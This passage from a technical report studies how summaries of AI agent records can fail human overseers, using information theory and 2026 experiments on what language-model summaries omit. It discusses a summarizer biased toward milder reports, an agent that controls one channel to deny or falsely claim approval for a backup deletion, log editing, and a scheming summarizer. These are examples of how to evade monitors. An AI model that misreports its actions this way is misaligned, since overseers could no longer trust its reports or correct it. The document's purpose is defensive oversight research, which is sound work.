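The inequality applies again at each level of hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual records and then summarizes those summaries. If the first-level summaries omit a deletion, even a more capable model at the second level cannot recover it from those summaries alone. It would need another source of information or the original record, which it can reach if the summaries include source links.

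This compares a summary with its own source, but an organisation usually has to choose between two summaries. Counting bits of information about Y does not settle the choice, since the sparing summarizer conveyed more bits than the generous one and led to worse decisions. David Blackwell found the condition for a ranking that holds whatever the decision. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, summarizes his 1953 theorem. Report S is at least as good as report T for every decision problem exactly when adding noise to S can produce T:

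p(t | y) = Σ g(t | s) p(s | y),

where the sum runs over s and the rule g does not depend on y. One direction is easy to see. Someone who has S can apply g, obtain a substitute for T and then decide as a reader of T would, so S cannot be worse. The other direction is the surprising one. If no such g exists, there is some set of actions and costs for which T is better.

Neither the sparing nor the generous summarizer passes this test against the other. The sparing one flags 90 percent of the serious records and no innocent ones, while the generous one flags all the serious records and about 9 percent of the innocent ones. A reader with only the sparing flags could be sure of catching every serious act only by flagging every record, and one with only the generous flags could be sure of avoiding false alarms only by removing every flag. By Blackwell's theorem, each summarizer must therefore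 give its reader a lower total loss than the other under some assignment of losses to errors. If each missed act loses 1,000 units, the generous summarizer does better, as before. If each loses 50, the sparing summarizer's reader loses 90 + 10 × 50 = 590 units and the generous one's reader loses 1,000.

Stated probabilities are always at least as useful as the labels "open" and "leave closed", because anyone can derive the labels from the probabilities. But when two summaries select different facts, such as one about permissions and one about spending, each is better for its own question, and no score can rank them for all future questions.

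Mahran's own theory reaches a related limit without using probabilities. It describes a judge by a *partition*, which sorts all possible inputs into cells that the judge cannot tell apart. If P(x) is what the judge perceives in input x, any verdict has the form g(P(x)), and

P(x) = P(x′) implies g(P(x)) = g(P(x′)).

A judge therefore gives the same verdict to everything in a cell. Mahran's example has 20 worked solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the final answer has ten cells, each holding one valid and one flawed solution. No marking scheme based only on the answer, however long, can separate the two.

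A cell is a set of records that all have the same summary. Suppose two agents deleted a backup, one with permission and one without, and both summaries say "cleaned up old files". The two records are in the same cell, so even the most careful reader of the summaries will treat them the same way, which will be wrong for one of them. An organisation can test for this by writing pairs of records that require different actions and checking whether their summaries differ. It doesn't need to know how often such cases occur or how much harm a mistake would do.

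Readers can take the same test. Mahran argues that someone who cannot distinguish the two cases and answers at random gets both right at most a quarter of the time. Five independent repetitions reduce the chance of a perfect score to less than one in a thousand. However, the theory assumes sharp cells, while real perception is noisy and graded. Mahran also leaves open how many pairs a tester would need to try to find one that the judge confuses. Asking the summarizer whether it has overlooked a distinction doesn't help, because it also gives the same answer to that question for every case in a cell.

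### Asking before or after the summary

Mahmood and Wagner study a sender who learns the distortion measure only when the data arrive, and a receiver who never learns it. They do so partly because users of the same system disagree about quality. Some prefer compressed images with invented fine detail, and others prefer blurrier images without it.

With a finite list of m possible measures, the sender and receiver can agree on a separate code for each. The message then starts with a label for the code in use, which adds log₂ m bits to the whole batch. An infinite range of measures seems to require an infinite list, but Mahmood and Wagner show that for n symbols the number of measures that need separate treatment grows only as a power of n. Under some regularity conditions, their best code exceeds the rate-distortion function by about

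(K/2 + 1) (ln n)/n

nats per symbol, where K is the number of possible reports for each symbol. For two possible reports and 10,000 records, this leading term comes to about 27 bits in total.

So not knowing the question in advance adds little to the length of the summaries, provided the reviewer chooses it before the summarizer writes. Suppose there are 50 possible yes-or-no questions about each record, each with an independent 1-in-100 chance of "yes". If the reviewer picks one first, an exact answer for all 10,000 records takes 808 bits, plus about 6 to identify the question. If the reviewer picks afterwards, the summaries must already contain the answers to all 50, which takes about 40,400 bits. This is a strong argument for keeping the records and summarizing them again when the question changes, although doing so requires enough computation to process every record again.

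A short report that the reader can expand is a compromise between these options. William Equitz and Thomas Cover worked out its theory, *successive refinement*, in 1991. They asked when a sender can split a message in two so that the first part alone is as good as any message of its length, and both parts together are as good as any message of the combined length. The condition is that the coarse description X̂₁ can be derived from the fine one X̂₂ without another look at the source:

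X → X̂₂ → X̂₁.

Yes-or-no variables under Hamming distortion satisfy this condition. In the running example, a first part of 354 bits leaves 0.5 percent of verdicts wrong, and a second part of 340 bits reduces that to 0.1 percent. A single message would need the same total, 694 bits, to reach 0.1 percent. Some other sources don't satisfy the condition, so splitting the message takes extra bits.

Their result uses the same distortion measure for both parts, but a reviewer may expand a report because the question has changed. A first part about permissions may not help answer a question about spending. Reviewers also choose which records to expand from the short reports alone. If those reports describe both an innocent record and a serious one as "routine maintenance", reviewers will expand both or neither. The short report therefore has to contain enough to show which records deserve a closer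 look, however detailed the longer version is.

### A summarizer that prefers a milder response

Engineering work on goal-oriented communication usually measures a message's value by its contribution to the agents' shared objectives, as Charalambous and colleagues do. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied what happens when the agents' objectives differ.

Let the severity of what an agent did be a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The summarizer observes t and sends a message, and the reviewer then chooses a response a. The reviewer wants the response to equal the severity, so the reviewer's loss is (a − t)². The summarizer prefers a response that is milder by a fixed bias b, so its loss is (a − t + b)². Both sides know b, and messages affect the losses only through the reviewer's response, a setup economists call *cheap talk*.

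Exact reporting cannot last under these conditions. If the reviewer believed every figure, the summarizer would do best to report t − b. A reviewer who expected this would add b back, which would give the summarizer a reason to subtract more. Crawford and Sobel proved that the only reporting that can last divides the range into intervals and reveals just which interval contains t. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes some incorrect statements in their proof without changing the theorem.

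Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the number of intervals for this uniform-quadratic case. Let the boundaries be t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_p = 1, where p is now the number of messages. A reviewer who knows only the interval does best to choose its midpoint. When t lies exactly on a boundary, the summarizer must be indifferent between the messages on either side, since otherwise the boundary would move. Its ideal response t_i − b is therefore halfway between the two midpoints:

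t_i − b = (t_{i−1} + 2t_i + t_{i+1}) / 4.

Rearranging gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) − 4b,

so each interval is shorter than the one below it by 4b. The lengths add up to 1, which makes the top interval 1/p − 2b(p − 1) long. This has to be positive. For b = 0.05, three messages leave a top interval of 0.133, while four would require a length of −0.05. At most three distinct messages survive.

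The intervals run from 0 to 0.533, from 0.533 to 0.867 and from 0.867 to 1. They could be labelled "minor", "serious" and "very serious", although Dean notes that any three names would work. The report conveys about 1.4 bits, however long it is. With a bias of 0.1 it can distinguish only two intervals, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the reviewer learns nothing from it. Even when the bias is small, there is always another equilibrium in which the reviewer ignores the report and the summarizer has no reason to make it informative.

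When the summarizer's bias b is 0.05, the three messages reduce the reviewer's average squared error from 0.083 without any report to 0.016. Letting the summarizer choose the response would reduce it further, to b² = 0.0025. This favours delegation only when the bias is small and known. When the bias is above about 0.29, delegation is worse than responding without any report.

The limit of three messages applies to a single, noiseless message. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show that a small chance of random error can improve the outcome at almost every level of bias. They recall Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it was lost or never sent. This doubt can make the sender willing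 to communicate where a reliable message would have failed. A second round of conversation can also help. These schemes are a fragile basis for oversight because they depend on both sides drawing exactly the right conclusions from the noise.

Making statements checkable is more practical. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Source links move a summary towards verifiable disclosure, though the summarizer can still leave things out. A sceptical reviewer can treat a missing item as bad news, but only after noticing the omission. A form with a compulsory line for permissions makes that omission visible, unlike a free-form summary.

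### How a reviewer could tell that the summaries are failing

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) study a user who needs help from a server but does not know its language. A hypothetical referee watches the exchange and decides whether the user's goal has been achieved. The user may not have access to this verdict, so they need a substitute called *sensing*, a yes-or-no signal that they can compute. Sensing is *safe* if it turns negative, perhaps after a delay, whenever the exchange is making no progress. It is *viable* if it always stays positive with at least one server.

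Their standard example is a computer that doesn't know which format a printer expects. It can try each format in turn and check what comes out. Their main theorem is that if each server in a class can help some user whose sensing is safe and stays positive throughout, then a single strategy works with every server in the class. The strategy tries approaches in turn and drops each one when the sensing signal turns negative. They also prove that sensing is necessary for goals that allow only one attempt.

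A person at a printer can look at the page, but a reviewer has no such direct check on whether a summary left out a serious act. Several signals might take its place:

| Signal | Positive with a good summarizer? | Negative when serious acts go unreported? |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is clear and detailed | Yes | No |
| The summarizer states that it left nothing out | Yes | No |
| No harm has come to light | Usually | Only if the harm is visible, and often late |
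| The summaries report serious acts planted in test records | Yes | Only if real acts resemble the planted ones and the summarizer treats both alike |
| The summary agrees with a log that the model cannot write | Yes | Only if the act leaves a trace in the log |

The first two are viable but not safe, and they are the easiest to obtain. Planted acts are more informative because the tester knows the right answer and can judge the summary against it. Mahran's theory gives a reason for caution even with planted acts. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator can make can pass any test the evaluator can grade, and passing does not show how it will behave on other records.

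Trying approaches until one works also produces failures along the way, which matter more in oversight than in printing. In the main setting of Goldreich and colleagues, the exchange continues forever and success means failing only finitely often. A few spoiled pages are harmless, but one of those early failures could be an unreported break-in. The number of failures can grow with how far down the list the right approach is, and they prove that no general method does much better. They present their strategies as proofs of feasibility and advise against implementing them. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet*, a 2022 survey, likewise concludes that the theory can guide only very simple systems, such as a server talking to a printer. For a reviewer, the theory's most useful lesson is that an oversight system should have a signal that turns negative when reporting fails.

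Mahran analyses the last signal in the table, agreement with an independent source. An evaluator reads several channels, such as a summary, a reasoning trace and a system log, and the model controls one of them. The evaluator accepts a set of readings only if some possible situation would produce all of them. The model can then make the evaluator mistake one situation for another exactly when every channel outside its control reads the same in both and the controlled channel would otherwise read differently.

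Consider an agent that may have deleted a backup, and suppose it controls what the summary says. The organisation also has a server log and a register of approvals:

| What happened | Server log | Approvals register |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | no deletion | no approval |
| Approved deletion | deletion | approval |
| Unapproved deletion | deletion | no approval |

If the reviewer has only the server log alongside the summary, the agent can claim that an unapproved deletion was approved. If the reviewer has only the register, the agent can deny that any deletion took place. A reviewer with both can detect either lie, but the agent could still hide anything neither source records, such as whether it copied the backup first.

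The result holds only if the reviewer checks the channels against each other for contradictions and the other channels keep giving true readings. If the agent can edit the server log, the log no longer counts as one of these channels. Asking the agent to explain itself at greater length doesn't add a channel, because the agent controls that text as well. A second summarizer helps only if it distinguishes records that look the same through the existing channels, so running the same one twice doesn't help.

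Independent channels also help against the bias in the cheap-talk example. Suppose a log records which tenth of the severity scale contains t. With a bias of 0.05, the summarizer can't credibly narrow down t any further within an interval that short. But the log alone reduces the average squared error to about 0.0008, a twentieth of the error with the three cheap-talk messages.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

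Rate-distortion theory assumes independent draws from a known distribution, which fits agent records poorly. Mahmood and Wagner's codes remove only the need to know the probabilities in advance. A new model version can change how often serious acts occur, and agents that share files can repeat one another's misconduct, which makes serious acts cluster. The organisation may then unknowingly set its error limit above the real frequency of serious acts, and a summarizer that gives the same report every time will pass.

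Summarizers and reviewers also don't fully know what the other knows or believes, which *Communication Amid Uncertainty* describes as the main cause of misunderstanding between senders and receivers. A summarizer might write "used the stored credentials", assuming the reviewer knows this was forbidden. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule will pass over the phrase, even though the information is in the text.

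A fixed cost function is doubtful too. Gündüz and colleagues recall Shannon's remark that, even for speech and music, the ear and brain determine "a number of evaluations", not just one. A security team and a finance team would weigh the same omission differently, and either might change its weighting after an incident. The summarizer can adapt if a team states its new weighting before the summarizer runs, but existing summaries will still reflect the priorities of whoever commissioned them.

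Cheap talk theory assumes an equilibrium in which both sides know the bias and respond to it as well as possible. A language model's reports come from its training and need not reflect any calculation about how a particular reviewer will react. The model may report honestly where the theory predicts three vague categories, or it may be biased in different directions on different subjects. Reviewers rarely know the size of the bias or even its direction. Blume and colleagues describe versions of the game with some honest senders, with naive receivers and with an unknown bias, and the results differ. The limit of three messages therefore does not predict what a language model will report, but it does show that making a report longer does not resolve a conflict of aims.

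The data-processing inequality and Mahran's result about cells hold without assuming known frequencies, agreement on how serious each error is, or an equilibrium. They show what a reader cannot recover from a summary, but how often a particular model leaves out something important has to be measured on real summaries.

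## Experiments that count what summaries leave out

Three studies from 2026 measured what language models leave out when they condense long material. Two used lectures, papers and software documents, and the third used records of agents playing small games. Each started from a list of items a good summary should preserve and checked which ones the summary kept. The simplest such score is fact coverage.

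### Facts that the model read and then dropped

A summarizer may omit a fact because it never took the fact in, or because it dropped the fact while writing. Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, separated these causes. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a recording, or a paper as page images, and asked for an exhaustive and faithful review, which this report calls a long summary. Their 21 test cases came from ten recordings of 26 to 85 minutes, one of them used twice, and ten papers of 9 to 176 pages. For each case, GPT-5.4 extracted about 50 short factual statements, called probes, from a reference transcript, then marked each probe as covered or missing. It separately listed the summary's unsupported claims.

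Summaries from a single call covered 65 percent of the probes on average. When Li and Shi asked the same model only to transcribe the sources, its transcripts contained 99.9 percent. Of the 362 probes missing from the single-call summaries, 361 appeared in the transcripts. The transcripts' high score partly reflects the test's design, because the probes came from a transcript by the same model. Still, the model could transcribe nearly everything its summaries left out, so the loss occurred when it wrote the summaries.

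The remedy was to split the work into two calls, one to transcribe the source and one to write the summary from the transcript alone. For a 42-minute talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, this raised coverage from 32 to 49 of 51 probes and cut unsupported claims from 13 to 3. Across all 21 cases, average coverage rose to 77 percent and unsupported claims fell by about four per summary. Coverage improved in 16 of the cases.

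Li and Shi tested whether a single call could do as well as the two-call version if the model had more reasoning. They varied the reasoning budget 256-fold on eight cases, and the largest budget gave almost the same coverage as the default. The model used the extra reasoning to plan the summary and never wrote out the source. They also asked for a transcript and a summary in one response. In three of the eight cases, the model used up its output on the transcript before reaching the summary, and in four of the other five it covered less than the two-call version.

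The average gain came from the recordings, where mean coverage rose from 62 to 84 percent. For the papers, it was 69 percent with either method. Agent records are already text, and many are far longer than the longest of these papers, so an extra transcription step will probably do little for them. The papers also exposed two weaknesses of the method. The second call could write only a couple of thousand words, too few for a long source. It also filled gaps from memory. Where one transcript mentioned only "Reference 2 (Cotter)", Claude Opus 4.7 added a year and a report number that it must have learned in training. A summarizer of agent records might likewise report that an agent ran a routine safety check when the agent had skipped it.

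### Summaries written from other summaries

To give the second call more room on four long papers, Li and Shi divided the transcript into sections and had Gemini summarize each one. They then either joined the section summaries end to end or had the model merge them into one text, which is a small case of hierarchical summarization. Coverage changed as follows:

| Paper | One summary of the whole transcript | Section summaries joined end to end | Section summaries merged by the model |
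|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pipes | 78% | 94% | 58% |
| Solar cells | 74% | 82% | 10% |
| Strong magnetic fields | 68% | 74% | 12% |
| Fairness in AI | 40% | 52% | 32% |

Joining kept more facts than a single summary but produced more unsupported claims, while merging lost facts on every paper. These results come from single runs. When Li and Shi repeated the joined version five times on the last three papers, it again kept more facts than a single summary for two of them, but not for the one on magnetic fields. Merging does not always lose facts, since Claude Opus 4.7 kept 98 percent of the probes when it merged its section summaries of the heat-pipe paper.

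Liu (2026) directly measured the effect of repeated summarization in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text games, called worlds, each with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps display the settings the dials need. Each attempt, or life, earns a score from 0 to 5. Agents that know nothing about a world almost never reach the goal in one life, but those that read a note by the designer usually do. The designer's notes are at most 300 characters, so the rules of every world fit within that limit.

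The rules of the 56 worlds contain 323 facts, five to eight per world. To grade an agent's note, a reader model sees only the note and answers a multiple-choice question about each fact, with "the note does not say" as one option. Each fact therefore counts as right, wrong or absent, which separates false statements from omissions. Two reader models agreed on 91 percent of 1,591 judgements.

Liu then compared four ways of passing knowledge through eight lives. These are the average scores of the model gpt-6.1-sol in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where notes lost it the most:

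| Who plays | What the player receives | What the note's writer reads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent throughout | Its own full history | (no note) | 4.24 |
| A new agent each life | The full record of earlier lives | (no note) | 4.29 |
| A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The previous note and the latest life | 1.65 |

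Each row differs from the one above it in one respect, so the total loss of 2.59 points splits into three parts. Changing the agent caused no loss. Compressing the record once into 300 characters lost 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lost another 1.82, or 70 percent of the total. That share was 82 percent for gpt-6-astra, the strongest of the six models, but only 40 percent for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, which lost as much from the single compression as from writing notes from notes. Because Liu chose the worlds with the highest losses, the absolute figures are larger than usual. Over all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol lost 0.64 points, and writing each note from the record recovered 0.39 of those points.

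Fact coverage moved in the same direction. On 12 graded worlds, gpt-6.1-sol stated 24 percent of the facts correctly in its late notes when it worked from the previous note and 47 percent when it worked from the record. In 89 percent of cases, a fact stated correctly in one note was also stated correctly in the next, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 percent of the time.

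Liu's explanation is that a note carries conclusions, and some rules take several lives to work out. A writer who has seen one life has no reason to mention how the lamps were lit, so the next writer can't compare those readings with its own. Asking writers to record their evidence, revise the old note or keep a ledger of open questions made little difference. Longer notes did help, and a chain of notes written from notes scored 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because the notes had room for observations that nobody yet understood.

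Misconduct can be spread over several records in the same way. One agent saves a password in a shared file, and a week later another agent uses it. A summary of the first record may leave out the file because saving it looked harmless. A model that reads only the summaries then can't connect the two events, as the data-processing inequality implies. Liu's chains pass one note along a line, whereas hierarchical summarization usually merges many summaries at once. Liu also does not claim that the size of the loss carries over from small artificial worlds to real work. The direction of the result is still a reason to write a weekly report from the week's records instead of from seven daily reports. If the records are too long to reread, the upper-level summarizer should at least be able to search them.

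### Omissions that leave no trace in the summary

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested how many omissions a careful reader could find without the record. The test used documents that developers write with an AI model in a long conversation. In Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model, fresh copies of a model that have not seen the conversation review the finished document. The document corresponds to a summary, and the conversation to the record.

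Farrag had models plant nine defects in each of 47 public design documents and write a matching conversation for each document. Three defects were decisions made in the conversation but missing from the document. Three were conflicts with requirements stated only in the conversation, for example when the developer asks for commands to expire after 60 seconds and the design sets the limit at five minutes. The other three, such as contradictions, were visible in the document itself. The same Opus model then checked every document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

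| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found from the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 401 of 423 (94.8%) | 264 of 423 (62.4%) |
| Conflict with the conversation | 416 of 423 (98.3%) | 1 of 423 (0.2%) |
| Defect visible in the document | 370 of 423 (87.5%) | 374 of 423 (88.4%) |

The figure of 1 in 423 largely results from the design, because Farrag discarded any planted conflict that a model could spot from the document alone. It confirms that the remaining conflicts could not be spotted without the conversation, but it does not measure how common such conflicts are in practice. The comparison for omitted decisions is more informative because Farrag did not filter them in this way.

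A reader can find many omissions because they leave a visible gap. If a design requires event logging but never mentions how tests avoid writing to the disk, an experienced reader may ask about it. Someone who reads "the agent deleted the backup" may also ask who approved the deletion, but would have no reason to ask if the summary mentioned neither the backup nor the deletion. A false statement that fits its surroundings, such as "the agent had approval", can be even harder to notice than a gap if there is no source link to check.

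Rechecking the summary without the conversation helps little. Of the 141 omitted decisions, the document-only checker missed 43 in all three attempts. To avoid judging it only on its known failures, Farrag also tested how often it caught an omission on the third attempt after missing it in the other two. It caught 11 of 140, while the checker with access to the conversation caught 121. Google's five-stage tool, which also used only the document, took about five times as long as a single check and found 54 percent of the omitted decisions.

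These conversations were easier to search than most agent records because they were about 2,000 words long and stated each decision once, in plain terms. The checker still found 92 percent of the omitted decisions on 15 documents with conversations of about 10,000 words, but that result may not hold for a record of several million words. Farrag also used the same family of models to prepare the materials and do most of the checking.

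Even a checker with the full record can overlook omissions if it is asked too open a question. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. They removed a known fact from 293 notes and added or altered something in 202 others, then had eight versions of a model judge compare the notes with the transcripts. When something had been added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note below the intact version in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact had been removed, they did so in 50 to 63 percent, where 50 is chance.

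Fox and colleagues, who run a commercial evaluation product, suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 37 percent of the notes with omissions and 6 percent of the intact ones. The original eight judges had no reasoning budget, which may account for part of the difference. The method still missed most omissions, but the improvement supports using fact coverage, which also asks about specific facts instead of asking one open question.

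### How many omissions matter

An unweighted coverage score does not show how serious the omissions are. Medicine has the best data on this, because doctors have graded the severity of omissions. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran eight simulated consultations through seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with checked transcripts. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

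Omissions made up 84 percent of errors. Only 5.3 percent of omissions had an average rating of 4 or more, compared with 18.8 percent of invented statements, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60 percent of the severe errors. Longer notes did not reliably contain fewer severe errors. Most products seemed to have a fixed target length, so consultations of 5 and 11 minutes produced notes of similar size. If a summarizer of agent records had a fixed length limit, it would have to drop more from the runs in which more happened.

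Omissions in ordinary practice follow a similar pattern. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians check 356 drafts about their own patients. The physicians found omissions in 18 percent of the drafts. In seven drafts (2 percent), they rated the omissions 4 or 5 on a scale of potential harm. They could notice what was missing because they had been in the room, usually only hours earlier, whereas a reviewer of agent summaries has no such memory.

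*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 comparison of hospital records of patients with poisoning, found that physicians made an average of 0.68 omissions per record and GPT-5.1 made 1.45. Zero omissions would therefore be a stricter standard than these physicians met.

The 5.3 percent found by Draper and colleagues is the share of omissions that were severe. An overseer needs a different number, the share of severe facts that the summarizer omitted. Suppose the summaries omit 300 facts, of which 16, or 5.3 percent, are severe. If the records contained 40 severe facts, the summarizer omitted 40 percent of them, and if they contained 200, it omitted 8 percent. To distinguish these cases, someone has to count the severe facts in the records as well as the errors in the summaries.

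The same uncertainty affects the 65 percent coverage that Li and Shi measured. If a summarizer dropped serious acts as often as it dropped the average probe, it would leave out 35 of the 100 in the running example, and a reviewer who relied on the summaries would lose 35,000 units. The overall figure doesn't show whether this happens, so an evaluator should calculate coverage separately for the facts that would change the reviewer's decision.

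### Who writes the list and who checks it

A coverage score also depends on the list of probes. About 50 probes from a talk of several thousand words are themselves a summary, and a fact missing from the list has no effect on the score. In the study by Li and Shi, GPT-5.4 both wrote the probes and judged the summaries. As a check, they had Claude write new lists for seven cases. On the Karpathy talk, the two-call method gained 33 percentage points with the original list. With Claude's list, it gained 40 points when GPT-5.4 judged the summaries and 24 when Claude did. The direction held in most of the seven cases, but the size of the gain depends on which model writes the probes and which judges the summaries.

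Human experts do not automatically produce a better list. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes, the kind researchers often use as an answer key, with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of about 7 per note in one collection and 11 in the other. Fox and colleagues therefore built their own lists from the transcripts.

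In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead used past practice to determine what matters. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's file a clinician would include in the summary, then flagged important sentences that an AI summary did not cover. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of these flags. At least one confirmed 141 as real omissions, but both confirmed only 71. Overseers of AI agents have no comparable archive of expert summaries, and a model trained on one would learn to overlook whatever past reviewers overlooked. Planted defects like Farrag's avoid disputes over what is missing, but they cover only the kinds of act the tester thought of.

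Weighting the facts by importance adds another judgement. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of the same details without guidance, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the models and many of the items also differed. An organisation that wants weighted coverage should therefore write down what makes an omission serious before anyone grades the summaries.

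Checking a listed fact against a summary is the most dependable step. Li and Shi's two judges typically agreed on about 94 percent of the probes. Farrag tested three judges by adding known findings and sham ones to the material. The judges recognized 3,362 of 3,384 known findings and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 sham ones. Counts of unsupported claims are much less stable. When GPT-5.4 judged one long summary four times, it counted between 47 and 97 such claims, while coverage stayed at 81 percent.

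When a model judges which suspected errors are real, its instructions can matter more than its accuracy. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, used such a judge. It confirmed 9.3 percent of a sample under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent of the same sample under a lenient one. Differences of this size could explain why omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in earlier audits but only 23 percent in this one. A coverage score or omission rate from one study therefore can't serve as a pass mark in another. It can show which of two summarizers leaves out less if both condense the same records and the evaluator uses the same list, judge and instructions for each.

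## Experiments that test whether readers of summaries decide correctly

An experimenter can test a summary by giving it to a reader, setting a task and checking whether the reader gets it right. If the same reader also attempts the task from the full record, the difference between the two results is an estimate of decision loss. Unlike counting omissions, this method doesn't require anyone to list the facts first. Most of these experiments use a language model as the reader because a model can repeat a task thousands of times, but a few use people.

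### Teaching an invented language to a weaker model

Researchers interested in the oversight of automated research ran such a test in 2026. It was a miniature version of a problem in which an overseer must decide whether to deploy a new agent based on 10,000 pieces of research by earlier agents, far too many to read. In the test, 100 short phrases with English translations stand for the research, and a summary should convey the grammar behind the phrases.

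One experiment used 48 artificial languages built from rules that occur in real ones. Each language had a few general rules, such as a word order and a plural ending, and some rarer exceptions. Three Claude models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) studied examples and wrote summaries of limited length. A much weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summaries to translate 40 new phrases in each language. Every model had a glossary, so the summaries only had to convey the grammar.

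| What Gemma had besides the glossary | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| A 150-token summary by Opus | 43% |
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Both | 50% |

Gemma did about as well with a summary of about 100 words as with the whole set of examples, since the difference between the first two results is within the margin of error. By the data-processing inequality, the summary can't contain more information about the grammar than the examples do. But Gemma was bad at working out rules from examples, and Opus had already done that work. A summary can therefore improve the decisions of a reader who can't extract everything from the record, even though it loses information. Having the examples as well as the summary still helped, which is a reason to keep the record available next to the summary. Gemma did better with both than with the examples alone in 39 of the 48 languages.

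### Why a competent model can write poor summaries

When given the examples, Opus translated 99 percent of the phrases correctly and Sonnet 93 percent. But Sonnet's best summaries helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples, and Haiku's helped less than 10 examples would have. Gemma's own summaries didn't help it at all.

One likely reason is that a model can translate a phrase by comparing it with similar examples, whereas a summarizer has to state the rule. One of the languages puts the object first, then the subject, then the verb, but Sonnet wrote that the verb comes second. It also misread a prefix for animals as marking the singular. Opus stated all five rules correctly.

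In summaries under 150 tokens, all three models had to drop some rules, and Opus was better than the other two at keeping the rules that applied most often.

Gemma translated better with Opus's summary than with the complete rulebook that the researchers had used to create the language. They then cut the rulebook down to the rules Opus had included, and Gemma still did better with the summary, so the advantage came from how Opus phrased the rules and not from what it left out. Scoring the texts by fact coverage would have placed the full rulebook above the summary, because the rulebook states every rule.

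An agent that does good research may therefore explain it badly to its overseers, so evaluators need to test a model's summaries of a task separately from how well it does the task.

To test how summarizers handle contradictory evidence, the researchers also randomly changed the word order in some of the examples. Opus often stopped naming a fixed order when the examples conflicted, while Sonnet continued to name one even when half of them were wrong. In one language, Opus wrote that the words could come in any order, and Sonnet named a wrong order and called it flexible. A reviewer would have needed to know that the examples disagreed, but neither summary included this.

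### Longer summaries for translating and for checking

Gemma's translations were most accurate with summaries of 150 tokens from Opus or 200 tokens from the other two models. With longer summaries, accuracy fell 4 to 8 percentage points from its peak. The researchers think the longer summaries stated the same rules in more words, which made the rules harder for Gemma to apply.

Reviewers usually judge work instead of redoing it, so in a second test the reader checked translations. For each phrase, the researchers prepared one correct translation and one that broke a single grammar rule. Guessing would be right half the time. Longer summaries did no harm in this test. Gemma's accuracy rose with length until it levelled off at around 300 tokens, peaking at 77 percent, and the best summary was again more useful than all 100 examples. Extra words may matter less here because a checker only has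 to notice one violation, rather than get every rule right as a translator must.

The difference is clearer with an even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. No summary improved its translations, but it could tell correct translations from incorrect ones 64 percent of the time with Opus's 150-token summary, compared with 51 percent with only the glossary. Likewise, an overseer who could not have done the research might be able to check some of it from a good summary. The best length for a summary also depends on what its reader has to do, so an organisation should test summaries on the task its reviewers perform.

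These figures are weak evidence about how summaries handle rare findings. Each rule appeared in the test phrases as often as in the examples, so omitting a rare one barely lowers the score, just as missing rare serious acts barely affected average distortion. The researchers warn that an overseer could miss an important but rare result. They add that the best summary for a weak reader might omit a rare rule because the rule is confusing, although they did not observe this.

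They also assume that the summarizer isn't scheming, meaning that it doesn't deliberately mislead its overseers to pursue its own aims. They say summarization does not help if the summarizer is scheming. Nothing in the experiment gave the summarizer a reason to mislead Gemma, so the results concern its ability to inform a reader, not its willingness to do so.

### Scoring a summary by its information

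Testing readers requires a new task for each kind of record. He, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, looked for a score that would work without one. They study systems in which a small model, the compressor, condenses a long document and a larger model, the predictor, answers a question from the condensed text. Their score is an estimate of the mutual information between the document X and the condensed text Z:

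Î(X; Z) = average of [ log p(z | x) − log( (1/N) Σ p(z | x′) ) ].

Here z is a summary of document x, and the sum runs over all N documents in the set, including x. The average is over all documents and several summaries of each. A language model can calculate its probability of writing a given text after reading a given document, so every term can be computed. A summary scores well if it is much more likely given its own document than given the others. "The patient improved after treatment" would score close to zero because it would fit many medical files.

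The smallest compressors sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues used a somewhat larger model from a different family to calculate the probabilities. This substitution could introduce its own errors.

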